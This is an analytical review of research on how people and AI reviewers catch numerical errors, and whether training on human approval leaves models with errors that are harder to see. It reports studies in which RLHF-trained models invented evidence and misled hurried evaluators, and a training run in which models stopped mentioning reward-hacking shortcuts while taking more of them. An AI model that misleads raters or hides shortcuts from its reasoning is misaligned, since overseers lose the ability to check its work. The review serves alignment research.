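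People also adjust their trust to the errors they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI system that generated diagrams and made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. They used the system less when they observed more errors. To the researchers' surprise, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

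The experiment varied how often the system erred, not how large its errors were, but it suggests another problem with training that removes only conspicuous errors. People learn from these errors that a system is unreliable. Without them, people will see fewer errors, trust the system more, and probably check it less. Some of this extra trust would be justified, because the system would make fewer errors, but people can't tell how many of the remaining errors they are missing.

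### Models as reviewers

Several recent experiments suggest that, at least without detailed instructions, language models often don't recompute figures that people only glance at, even though a model can read a whole document in seconds and doesn't get bored.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research manuscripts and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Each error contradicted something else in the manuscript, so a careful reviewer could find it. The models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and references.

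Detection depended strongly on the kind of error. One typical numerical error changed a speed-up in the abstract from 2.25 times to 2.5 times, which is 11% too high, but left the correct figure in the results. Reading only the text, with the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found 36% of such contradictions and Qwen found 1%. Both did better with invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant and then giving a p-value of 0.08. A reviewer needs only one sentence and a well-known rule to spot such a claim. Pixtral-Large found 67% of these claims and Qwen found 28%.

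With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends. In one, Alharbi changed a sentence to say that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper, while the tables showed that it rises. Few errors could matter more to a reader, but the false sentence is as fluent as the true one and contains no number that looks wrong.

The models' scores also barely distinguished good manuscripts from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected manuscripts an average score of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Working from text alone, the models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. If used in training, scores this uniform would reward a sound answer barely more than a flawed one.

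Alharbi's experiment has two weaknesses. The same model, Pixtral-Large, proposed the errors, reviewed the manuscripts and judged whether each review had found the errors, though people who checked 63 of its judgments agreed with 92.1% of them. Both models were much less capable than the best ones available in 2026.

Stronger models did somewhat better on a harder set of errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine learning papers. Each error invalidated one of its paper's main claims. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error.

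| Model | Found in its top three passages | Found in its top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Following up even the best result takes a lot of reading. If GPT 5 listed ten passages for every paper, only about 4% of those passages contained the planted error. Xi and colleagues had filtered out trivial changes, which partly explains the low rates. They did not grade the errors by size, so the benchmark shows only that models can miss errors with severe consequences.

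### How severity affects models

The best evidence on severity comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, whose researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with several review systems. Newer models have since replaced these, but they are much closer to current ones than those in the other experiments. Averaged over the reviewers that worked reasonably well, detection of numerical errors rose with severity:

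| Papers | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |

The trend was statistically significant for machine learning and narrowly missed significance for astrophysics. Severity depended only partly on the size of the error. The subtle errors included changing a constant from 360 to 370 and a count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269. Reducing a sample of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 counted as a clear error, and turning 14 dwarf galaxies into 140 counted as a blatant one. The blatant errors also included percentages that add up to more than 100, which a reviewer can reject without knowing the right values.

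When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 only for a referee report, its detection rate rose much more steeply than the average as errors became more blatant. It found 42% of the subtle numerical errors and all of the blatant ones in astrophysics, and 47% and 100% in machine learning. These rates are imprecise because there were at most 15 errors at each level, but the difference is large. A strong model that reads a paper without specific instructions seems to check numbers somewhat as people do.

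Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, found 42% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request and 91% with long instructions. With the short request, it read the paper and replied. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the numbers. It had the same model and tools both times, so it could have recomputed the numbers in either case, but it usually did so only when told how.

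A shorter list of things to check also raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection of numerical errors in astrophysics from 56% to 87%, but the share of its flags that were false rose from 1% to 19%. Some of the gain from Alharbi's cross-checking instruction may also have come with more false alarms, which the reported detection rates would not show.

Prompts can determine how many errors a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages with grammatical errors. Yang told each model that a passage contained exactly two errors more than it really did, or two fewer (with a minimum of one). GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors per passage when told the higher number than when told the lower one, almost the full difference of four. The counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash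 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, though both models reported too few errors throughout.

Some of the extra errors were not real. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when Yang gave no number. When the prompt claimed there were six, GPT-4o repeated that one and invented five more. When the prompt gave a low number, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more accurate on a measure that gives extra weight to precision, which suggests that they kept the errors they had identified with the most confidence. Yang tested only grammar, but a prompt that implies there are few numerical errors might similarly make a model drop the subtle ones first.

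The wording of a question can affect error detection as much as the number in it. In Sakamoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 answered yes-or-no questions about whether numbers were wrong. It detected 31% of the wrong numbers when asked whether a number was an error, and 81% when asked whether it was correct. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 18% to 49%, so much of the difference probably came from a tendency to answer no.

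A model used as a grader must also judge how bad an error is. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students and several models to rate descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description had one wrong detail, made by changing a single Chinese character, so every error changed the text by the same amount. When they could see the picture, students gave about 53 to descriptions with the wrong age, 33 to those with the wrong colour of clothing and 25 to those with the wrong gender. GPT-4o gave 46, 48 and 37. Training on GPT-4o's scores would therefore do no more to prevent wrong colours than wrong ages, although people consider wrong colours much worse. Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as people, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people most closely overall. It is still an open question whether models also differ from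 people in how seriously they take a 10% error and a tenfold one.

### Whether people and models miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is r. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, and their misses are independent, 25% of the errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.54, 38.5% get past both, so the second reviewer finds less than a quarter of the errors the first one missed.

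That is the highest correlation that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports between any two of the six kinds of reviewer it compares. The lowest is about 0.2. For numerical errors alone, two of the best systems, Claude Code with long instructions and Skepthical, had a correlation of only 0.04. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models and checks numbers with code. Of the 45 numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, Skepthical missed about nine and Claude Code about four, and the correlation implies that they shared exactly one miss. A second shared miss would have raised the correlation to 0.23, so it is too early to conclude that the two systems miss errors independently.

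In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the 11 systems together missed seven, while the best one alone missed 29. If the systems had missed errors independently, the combined total would have been less than one, so some errors must have been hard for every system. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a developer who wants a second opinion needs a different model.

There is less evidence on people and models together. In Sakamoto and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had trouble with largely the same kinds of change as people did, such as doubling a number or moving it by ten. This suggests that a model may not catch the small errors a person overlooks, though it doesn't prove that the models and people missed the same individual errors. GPT-4 also detected some errors in Wikipedia passages that people had judged undetectable, perhaps because its training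 data included the original text.

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes an experiment in which radiologists and a model had more clearly different weaknesses. Shen, Wu and colleagues planted 64 errors in 50 reports, mixed these with 50 correct reports, and gave them to 12 radiologists and to DeepSeek-R1. After seeing six example reports, the model found 84% of the errors. The two junior radiologists in the same comparison found 52% and 53%, while more senior radiologists found 69% to 94%.

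The junior radiologists were even further behind in a mixed category that included wrong dates, wrong units and punctuation errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 92% of these errors, and each junior radiologist found 33%. Shen and colleagues give a real example in which a doctor described a liver lesion as 1.2 cm across and then summarised it as 1.2 mm. Changing one letter made the measurement ten times too small. Doctors wrote these reports, so the experiment doesn't show how radiologists would treat a similar slip in an AI draft.

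The planted errors made up an unrealistically large share of the material. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 ordinary reports, it found 117 real errors but also raised about 90 false flags. A radiologist would still have to decide which flags to believe, and could dismiss a correct one because the figure looks plausible.

People and models seem to agree fairly well on which errors are important once the errors have been found. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker judged 76 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, and the human researchers agreed on 62 of them. Overall, they gave the same verdict on about 86% of the mistakes, but the comparison covers only mistakes that the AI checker had found.

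How a developer builds the model reviewer probably makes a large difference to which errors it catches. A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it will tend to miss the errors they miss. A separate model that recomputes the figures can catch those errors, but one that only reads the answer and judges whether it seems right may not.

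## Training experiments on whether approval favours errors that are hard to see

A reward model will tend to miss the errors that its raters miss. Training on its scores could make those errors more common, leave them as common as before, or remove them along with the errors that raters notice. No published experiment seems to have settled which of these happens with numerical errors by measuring their size before and after training on human approval. Several experiments have tested parts of this question with other kinds of error.

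### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive experiment would use questions with known numerical answers, such as totals that a model must calculate from a table. The researchers would first measure how often raters catch errors of different sizes by showing them correct figures mixed with figures containing deliberate errors of random size. They would then train the model on the same raters' approval, and record the relative error of its answers to a separate set of questions before and after training.

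Experimenters would also need to train two identical copies of the model for comparison. An exact checker would score one copy's answers, to show which errors the model can learn to avoid. The other copy's answers would be scored by a checker that misses errors as often as the raters do on average, but at random, regardless of the size of the error. If small errors persisted under the raters but not under the random checker, the cause would be the raters' insensitivity to small errors, not just the number of errors they miss.

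The number of errors of each size matters as much as their share, because an increase in the share of errors that raters accept doesn't show that subtle errors have become more common. Suppose a model starts with 50 small and 50 large errors, and raters detect 10% of the small ones and 80% of the large ones. They accept 55% of the errors overall. If training reduces the errors to 27 small and 3 large, raters accept 83% of them, even though the model makes only about half as many small errors as before.

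That share can also rise if the model explains the same errors more persuasively. To distinguish this from a change in the size of the errors, the researchers would repeat the seeded-error test after training and attach the trained model's explanations to the same wrong numbers.

The experiment might need to be large. In the earlier example of a model that starts out 50% correct, training raised the share of answers with a small error only from 25% to 27%. Detecting a change of this size reliably takes about 7,500 answers before training and another 7,500 after. For questions that the model always gets wrong, where the share rose from 50% to 87%, about 20 answers before and 20 after would be enough. A program can compare the answers with the true values, so most of the cost would come from the ratings.

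Developers rarely publish even simple statistics on their raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report in their methods how often raters agreed. Even high agreement would not show that raters catch errors, since two raters who both overlook a 10% error still agree.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers, and paid people to judge the results.

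In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on test cases they wrote. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's own tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

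The models for the reading task were trained on scores from one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

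RLHF hardly changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
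| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The often-quoted increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage-point differences between the acceptance rates in the first and last rows. This means evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% on the reading task and from 70% to 52% on the programming task.

Approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount in the programming task. If correctness did not change, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The same calculation for the first row implies that approved wrong answers rose by about 11 percentage points as a share of all answers, while approved right answers fell by about 5 points. Evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

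The evaluators seem to have checked the trained models' work at least as carefully. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging the trained models, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a barely significant increase in errors.

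Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only from questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the possibility that training removed the conspicuous errors and left subtler ones. In the reading task, each question had only one wrong option, so the error was the same before and after training and only the argument for it changed.

The reading task therefore shows that training can lower the detection rate for an error that stays the same, but not whether a model moves towards smaller errors. In the formula for a plausibility check, the detection rate falls in this way when an explanation moves the checker's estimate towards the stated figure. If training has a similar effect on explanations of numbers, raters may start to miss errors they would once have noticed, and the detection curve measured before training will overstate their detection rate.

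### What made the wrong answers convincing

The models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found it more convincing after training. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong option with a loose argument about publishers' savings. After training, it presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and a gain of $16 billion a year to the American economy. An evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

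In this case, numbers made a false answer more credible, even though three minutes is probably too short to check several of them against a long passage. The example doesn't show whether a less plausible number would have worked as well.

Training also reduced contradictions in the models' arguments. Before training, one argument supported one option at the start and the other at the end, which evaluators could notice without opening the passage. After training, some obvious mistakes about cause and effect were replaced by subtler ones, and the models made better use of genuine extracts that only seemed to support the answer.

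In the programming task, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. The trained model also avoided code that might read past the end of a list, a common mistake evaluators looked for first. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them harder to understand and relied more on testing.

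The share of a problem's own tests that a program passes is a rough measure of how close it is to being correct. In four published examples, the wrong programs compare as follows:

| Example | Tests passed before training | Tests passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58.3% | 26.8% |
| B | 0% | 26.8% |
| C | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| D | 58.1% | 32.6% |

In all four cases, evaluators caught the errors in the earlier program and accepted the later one, even though the later one was further from correct in two of them. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate particular kinds of deception, so they are weak evidence about the average program. But they show that training can make errors subtler without making them smaller. A numerical equivalent would be a model that stops giving implausible totals for familiar quantities and starts making scale errors in units that few people know.

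Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### The dispute over the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect may come from faults in the experiment. They had planned to build on the work, but became suspicious when their own trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

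A later examination of the code for the reading task showed that the reward model never received the story. It received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

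The language model saw only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. GPT-4o may have misclassified some of them, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

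If a model doesn't know the answer to a question and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can improve the model's argument but not its accuracy. The theory predicts substitution on such questions, where the model always has to guess.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. Llama 2, the original language model, could not read such long texts, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also asked Llama 3.1 to reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Elsewhere they report that accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training, which is also a large improvement.

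This is good evidence that training on a reward model's scores can increase accuracy when both models have the information they need, but it does not show that the missing stories caused all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues also hid most of the story again while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, but the researchers did not test them separately.

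They also did not repeat the human study, so the 72% accuracy doesn't show whether people would find the wrong 28% of answers easier or harder to reject than before. Selective removal could have occurred unnoticed in the repaired experiment, because accuracy rises whenever a model makes fewer errors of any kind.

The critique covers the programming task less thoroughly. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit and lost their endings. The output limit may also have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain these models, and said they would be somewhat surprised if such limits explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

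In reply, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They added that many developers shorten texts during training because they lack the computing power to process longer ones. They also said they had never rewarded or asked for deception.

Comparing the reward model to hurried people is partly fair, because the evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token story that an average reader would need about 15 minutes to read. But in three minutes a person can look for the relevant paragraph or check whether a quotation appears in the text. The reward model could do neither, so it was a worse judge than the evaluators it stood in for.

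A model that reports a total usually has the source table, but the rater often does not. Neither experiment reproduced this situation. In the original experiment, both models lacked most or all of the story, and in the repaired one, both had it. A model that could find the right answer but had a poorly informed judge might learn to be accurate, since raters may still slightly prefer correct answers, or it might learn to give whatever figure they expect.

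### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google described a related effect in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes shows that the model is taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as passing a test without solving the problem. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

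Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the 26% increase in signs means that the model took 26% more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, it would then have taken 126 at the end, and the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who relied on the wording would have seen a 61% improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

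In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, such wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

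This closely resembles selective removal. The penalty applied to visible signs of a fault, which became rarer, while the fault survived in a form that was harder to see. As in substitution, hidden faults probably increased in number as well as in share.

But a shortcut has no relative error, and a model can stop mentioning one without changing the rest of its answer. To shrink a tenfold error to 10%, the model has to produce a different number. That may be much harder to learn, and a model that can get within 10% might often be able to give the right answer instead. The penalty was also automatic, so the run didn't test what people notice.

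A closer numerical equivalent would be a model that fills a gap in a table with a guess and says so. If raters mark down answers that admit to guessing, the model may learn to drop the admission and keep the guess. The error would stay the same size but become much harder to find. This would match the pattern in Google's result, but the run did not test it.

### Reward models and small differences

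Raters may slightly prefer a correct total of 1,000 to a wrong total of 1,100, but training will favour the correct total only if the reward model learns that preference and gives it more weight than irrelevant differences between the answers.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed in *RM-Bench* how easily a reward model can miss a subtle error. They had a model score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct one scored 4.48. A version made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66.

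Under the standard formula for preferences, a rater with these scores would choose the correct explanation over the short false one 50.2% of the time, and the longer false explanation over the correct one 54.5% of the time. Training can greatly amplify such small differences. With a drift penalty of β = 0.2, as in the earlier example, it would multiply the odds of the longer false explanation against the correct one by about 2.5, and with a weaker penalty of β = 0.05, by about 37.

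Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers. One of the best models chose the right answer in 70.1% of pairs on average. When the wrong answer had the more attractive length or formatting, state-of-the-art models were only 46.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Many of the pairs were right and wrong answers that GPT-4o had given to the same mathematics problem, but the researchers did not sort the wrong answers by how far off they were.

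Later reward models do better, though on a different test. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the one correct answer out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 89.8% |

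Skywork, a dedicated reward model, did best overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that the researchers used as a judge, did much better at mathematics, perhaps because it could work through the problems before choosing. If so, its advantage comes from recomputing answers, which doesn't depend on how wrong an answer looks. But Gemini did worse than the dedicated models on factual questions, where there is often nothing to recompute.

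An experiment on mathematical reward models suggests that their scores are sensitive to numbers but often don't depend on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the question had little effect on the scores. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four sets of problems from 64.4% to 66.5%. With the question deleted, accuracy still rose to 66.1%.

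Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more, especially on simple word problems. The scores evidently depended on whether the solution's figures matched the question. However, random replacements will often be far from the original values, and they may change every number in the question. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the reward model would score a solution that misreads a single 48 as 43 and then calculates everything else correctly. Such a solution is internally consistent, like the recurring figures in Ricketts's study that were all wrong by the same power of ten.

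Small differences between scores can also be meaningless. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers a reward model that measures quality in equal steps, with an error of less than half a step on each answer. It always scores a better answer above a worse one, so it would get a perfect score on a ranking test. But if its errors are spread evenly over that range, the scores of two equally good answers differ by more than a tenth of a step 81% of the time.

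If raters can't tell whether 1,000 or 1,100 is correct, an ideal reward model would score the two answers equally. A real one will usually score one of them slightly higher for some irrelevant reason, and may do so every time. Over many questions, these differences should favour correct and incorrect figures about equally, unless wrong answers share a feature that the reward model scores highly, such as a longer explanation.

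In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the choices people made when comparing texts, and the people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model and then used the model to pick the best of several answers. Its picks were no better than random, yet its own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

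The first part of that result is unsurprising, because preferences that are wrong half the time contain no information. Raters who can't distinguish a 10% error from a correct figure will choose wrongly half the time when comparing the two, but their preferences about tenfold errors remain reliable. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison could look accurate overall and keep scoring higher during training without learning anything about small errors.

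### Training on checked answers

If training on imperfect approval makes errors harder to see, training on checked answers should avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding their models only for choosing the correct option or writing programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the original rewards in evaluations of 160 questions.

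On the reading task, people often remained unsure about these models' answers because training on correctness had not improved the explanations. The models were right more often, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in another. A developer who compared the two training methods by approval alone would probably have chosen the one that misled people.

This comparison suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing. At least for programming, it also weakens the objection that the models couldn't improve. But the checked reward contained far more information than any rater could have given in a few minutes, so the comparison doesn't show how much a slightly more careful rater would help.

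In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, training on only about three tests per task barely reduced the models' accuracy and did not make wrong programs more common. Wen and colleagues used two tests and found little improvement in correctness, but they chose the tests that the original model's programs passed most often, which left less to learn, and their model often lacked part of the problem description. Zhang also identified wrong programs by running more tests and did not ask people to judge them, so the programs could have become harder for people to assess without the results showing it.

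Egashira and colleagues came closest to settling whether approval favours errors that are hard to see, because they knew exactly which errors their tolerant checker would miss and compared it with an exact checker. Almost all the remaining wrong answers had errors small enough to pass the tolerant checker.

That is selective removal, with an automatic checker in place of people. People's chance of noticing an error rises gradually with its size, so raters would still sometimes penalise errors a little smaller than those they usually notice. Unlike a checker with a fixed tolerance, raters also misjudge some correct answers and are influenced by explanations. The gradual rise in detection should help training remove small errors, but the other two differences could hinder it.

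### What researchers have shown and what they have argued

No experiment so far combines numerical errors sorted by size with training on people's approval.

| Experiment | Errors sorted by numerical size | Source of reward | Effect on errors the checker tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | No | Model of human judgments, without the story | People accepted the same errors more often |
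| Wen and colleagues, programming | No | Two easy tests | People accepted wrong programs more often |
| Chandna and colleagues | No | Model of human preferences, with the story | Not measured, but fewer errors overall |
| Google | No | Automatic penalty on visible shortcuts | Silent share more than tripled |
| Zhang | No | About three tests per task | Share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat or fell |
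| Egashira and colleagues | Yes, inside or outside the tolerance | Automatic check with a tolerance | Small errors remained after large ones had mostly gone |

Researchers have shown that training can remove large numerical errors and leave small ones when a checker reliably accepts the small ones. They have also shown that after a model trains on a flawed imitation of human judgment, hurried people can become worse at rejecting its wrong answers. The claim that these two effects combine, so that ordinary RLHF leaves a model with mostly small numerical errors, still rests on theory and analogy.

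The weaker version of that argument, that small errors disappear more slowly than large ones, seems likely wherever raters rely on plausibility checks. It requires only that the reward distinguish large errors from correct answers better than it distinguishes small ones. The stronger version, that small errors increase in number, is much less certain. The repaired reading experiment gives some reason to doubt it for questions that a model can answer and a judge can check, but it remains plausible where the model has to guess and the rater has only a rough idea of the answer.

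## The size of numerical errors in released models

Measurements of released models show that large numerical errors are still common on some tasks, though we would expect few of them if training on approval left models with mostly small errors. Large errors are rarer on other tasks, but often for reasons unrelated to approval.

### Scale errors in company filings

American companies usually report their figures in thousands or millions of dollars, and may say so only in a note elsewhere in the table. A model that misses the note gets the figure wrong by a factor of a thousand or a million. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor, describes a study that measured how often this happens. The researchers asked a language model for accounting figures, such as total assets, from 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. They supplied the reports as plain text, as HTML web pages, or in XBRL,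 a structured format that labels each number and gives the full amount in dollars.

The overall error rates below come from Lugo (2026), *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and the scale error rates come from Markelevich. The last column is the difference between the two rates.

| Format | All errors | Scale errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% | 10.08% |
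| HTML | 15.75% | 5.81% | 9.94% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% | 9.08% |

With plain text, the model got the scale wrong for about one figure in twelve, which is strong evidence that released models still make large errors. Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Markelevich told Lugo that a later version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

The table also shows how easily something other than approval can change the mix of errors. XBRL almost eliminated scale errors but reduced other errors by only about a tenth. Only the file format had changed, but someone who saw just the first and last rows might think that training had removed the largest errors and left the rest. The remaining errors, such as figures taken from the wrong line, could be of any size.

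Scale errors were also common in a test of smaller models. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) asked ten open models 1,000 questions each about recent company filings. The models had to quote the text that contained their answer, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine and included the number. Of the 944 wrong answers that passed this check, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were the wrong item.

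The program compared only digits, which are the same whether a figure is in thousands or millions. It therefore couldn't detect scale errors, even though some of them were among the largest.

When an answer failed the check, Nandula told the model which part it had failed and let it try again. Phi-4 retried 177 answers and corrected 31, but another 16 became wrong answers that passed. Without any training, the model had replaced some errors the check caught with errors it missed. None of the ten models ended up with fewer wrong answers that passed, and four had significantly more.

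Large errors are even more common when a model has to estimate a quantity instead of looking it up. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models got the order of magnitude right on 12% to 34% of estimation questions and were catastrophically wrong on 30% to 63%. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When the true quantity was ten times larger, their estimates were typically only three to six times larger. Human approval may do little to correct such errors, because people often miss errors of scale in unfamiliar quantities.

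### Everyday calculations and long sums

In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five models on 500 everyday calculations for *The ORCA Benchmark*. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

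Rounding or precision problems made up 34.7% of the errors, and calculation mistakes 33.4%. These categories describe what went wrong, not by how much. The published examples vary enormously in size:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Relative error | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of a deposit after 18 months | $53,892.27 | $53,890.45 | −0.003% | Rounding |
| Body mass index | 31.9 | 31.8 | −0.3% | Rounding |
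| Odds against matching five lottery numbers | 1 in 520,521 | 1 in 401,397 | −23% | Calculation |
| Adult weight of a puppy | 57.32 lb | 26.32 lb | −54% | Wrong assumption |
| Area of a six-pointed star | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² | −83% | Wrong formula |
| Power lost in a resistor | 42 mW | 294 mW | 600% | Wrong parameter |

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference after rounding. On average, the models got about 46% of the questions wrong. If we ignore rounding and precision errors, this falls to about 30%. Wrong formulas, assumptions and inputs caused almost as many failures as rounding did, and they can easily produce large errors.

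Small errors can also be hard to define. One question was how much a person would have at retirement after saving $500 a month at 7% a year, starting with $40,000. Grok 4's answer was $46,292 too high, or 4.6%. Herambourg and colleagues blame a slip in one step, but it accounts for only $48. Most of the gap must come from the monthly deposits. The reference answer assumes that deposits start earning interest only at the end of each year. If they earned interest from the month of deposit, at a monthly rate equivalent to 7% a year, the correct total would be about 2% higher. An apparent error of a few percent may therefore partly reflect a different assumption, which is much less likely for a tenfold error.

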